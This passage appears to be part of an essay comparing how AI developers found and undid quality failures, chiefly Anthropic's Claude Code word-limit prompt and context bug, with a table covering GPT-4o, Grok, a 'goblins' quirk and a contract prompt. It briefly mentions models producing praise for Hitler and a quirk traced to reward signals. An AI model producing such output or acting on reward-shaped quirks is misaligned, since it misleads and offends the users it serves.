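Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a prompt change that made a model worse at its task. Claude Opus 4.7 tends to write at length, which helps it with hard problems but uses more tokens. Anthropic added an instruction to the system prompt of Claude Code, its programming tool, limiting text between actions to 25 words and final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more.

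Anthropic found no loss of quality in several weeks of internal testing and released the change on 16 April 2026. While investigating user complaints, it ran broader tests and removed lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each. One test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

A small drop on one test out of several could be partly due to chance, although that is less likely because it appeared in two models. Anthropic believes the instruction caused the damage in combination with other prompt changes.

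From 26 March, another bug in the same product kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning from its context in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. Claude became forgetful and repetitive, although its weights had not changed. This bug was much harder to trace. Two unrelated experiments hid it during testing, and Anthropic took over a week to find the cause. The default reasoning effort had also been lower since early March, so users saw what looked like a general decline.

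### Onset, cause and reversal

| Case | Onset | How the developer traced the cause | Reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | On release | Reviewed several combined training changes | New prompt after three days, then a 24-hour rollback |
| Grok | Within hours | Removed instructions and retested | Switched off after 16 hours, then deleted the text |
| Contract prompt | After one revision | Compared separate scores | Restore an earlier prompt |
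| Goblins | Grew over several models | Audited reward signals over months | New training data and rewards; an instruction for GPT-5.5 |
| Claude Code word limit | On release | Removed lines and retested | Deleted the line after four days |

How quickly a company reacted seems to have depended mainly on how conspicuous the failure was, and praise for Hitler is much easier to notice than an occasional mention of goblins. Anthropic's four days also don't show how long a new problem would take to notice, because it had been investigating complaints since early March, before it added the word limit. These timings are therefore poor evidence that failures caused by a context are noticed sooner.

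Context has a clearer advantage in finding the cause of a problem. xAI and Anthropic could delete a line from the context and run the same model again. OpenAI would need eight versions of GPT-4o to test every combination of the three changes it names, and most of those versions would require a new training run. Testing each change separately isn't enough, because each had looked fine by itself. Grok's 11 instructions have 2,048 combinations, but testing one only requires running the model. In its published explanation of GPT-4o, OpenAI says only that each change may have contributed.

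OpenAI could easily reverse a change to the weights only when the previous model was still good enough to use, as it was with GPT-4o. Replacing GPT-5.5 with an earlier model would have meant losing GPT-5.5's other improvements, so OpenAI used a prompt to mask the fault.

Companies also chose to explain these failures publicly after users or staff had noticed them. If a prompt or training run made answers slightly worse and nobody noticed, there would be no public explanation to study.
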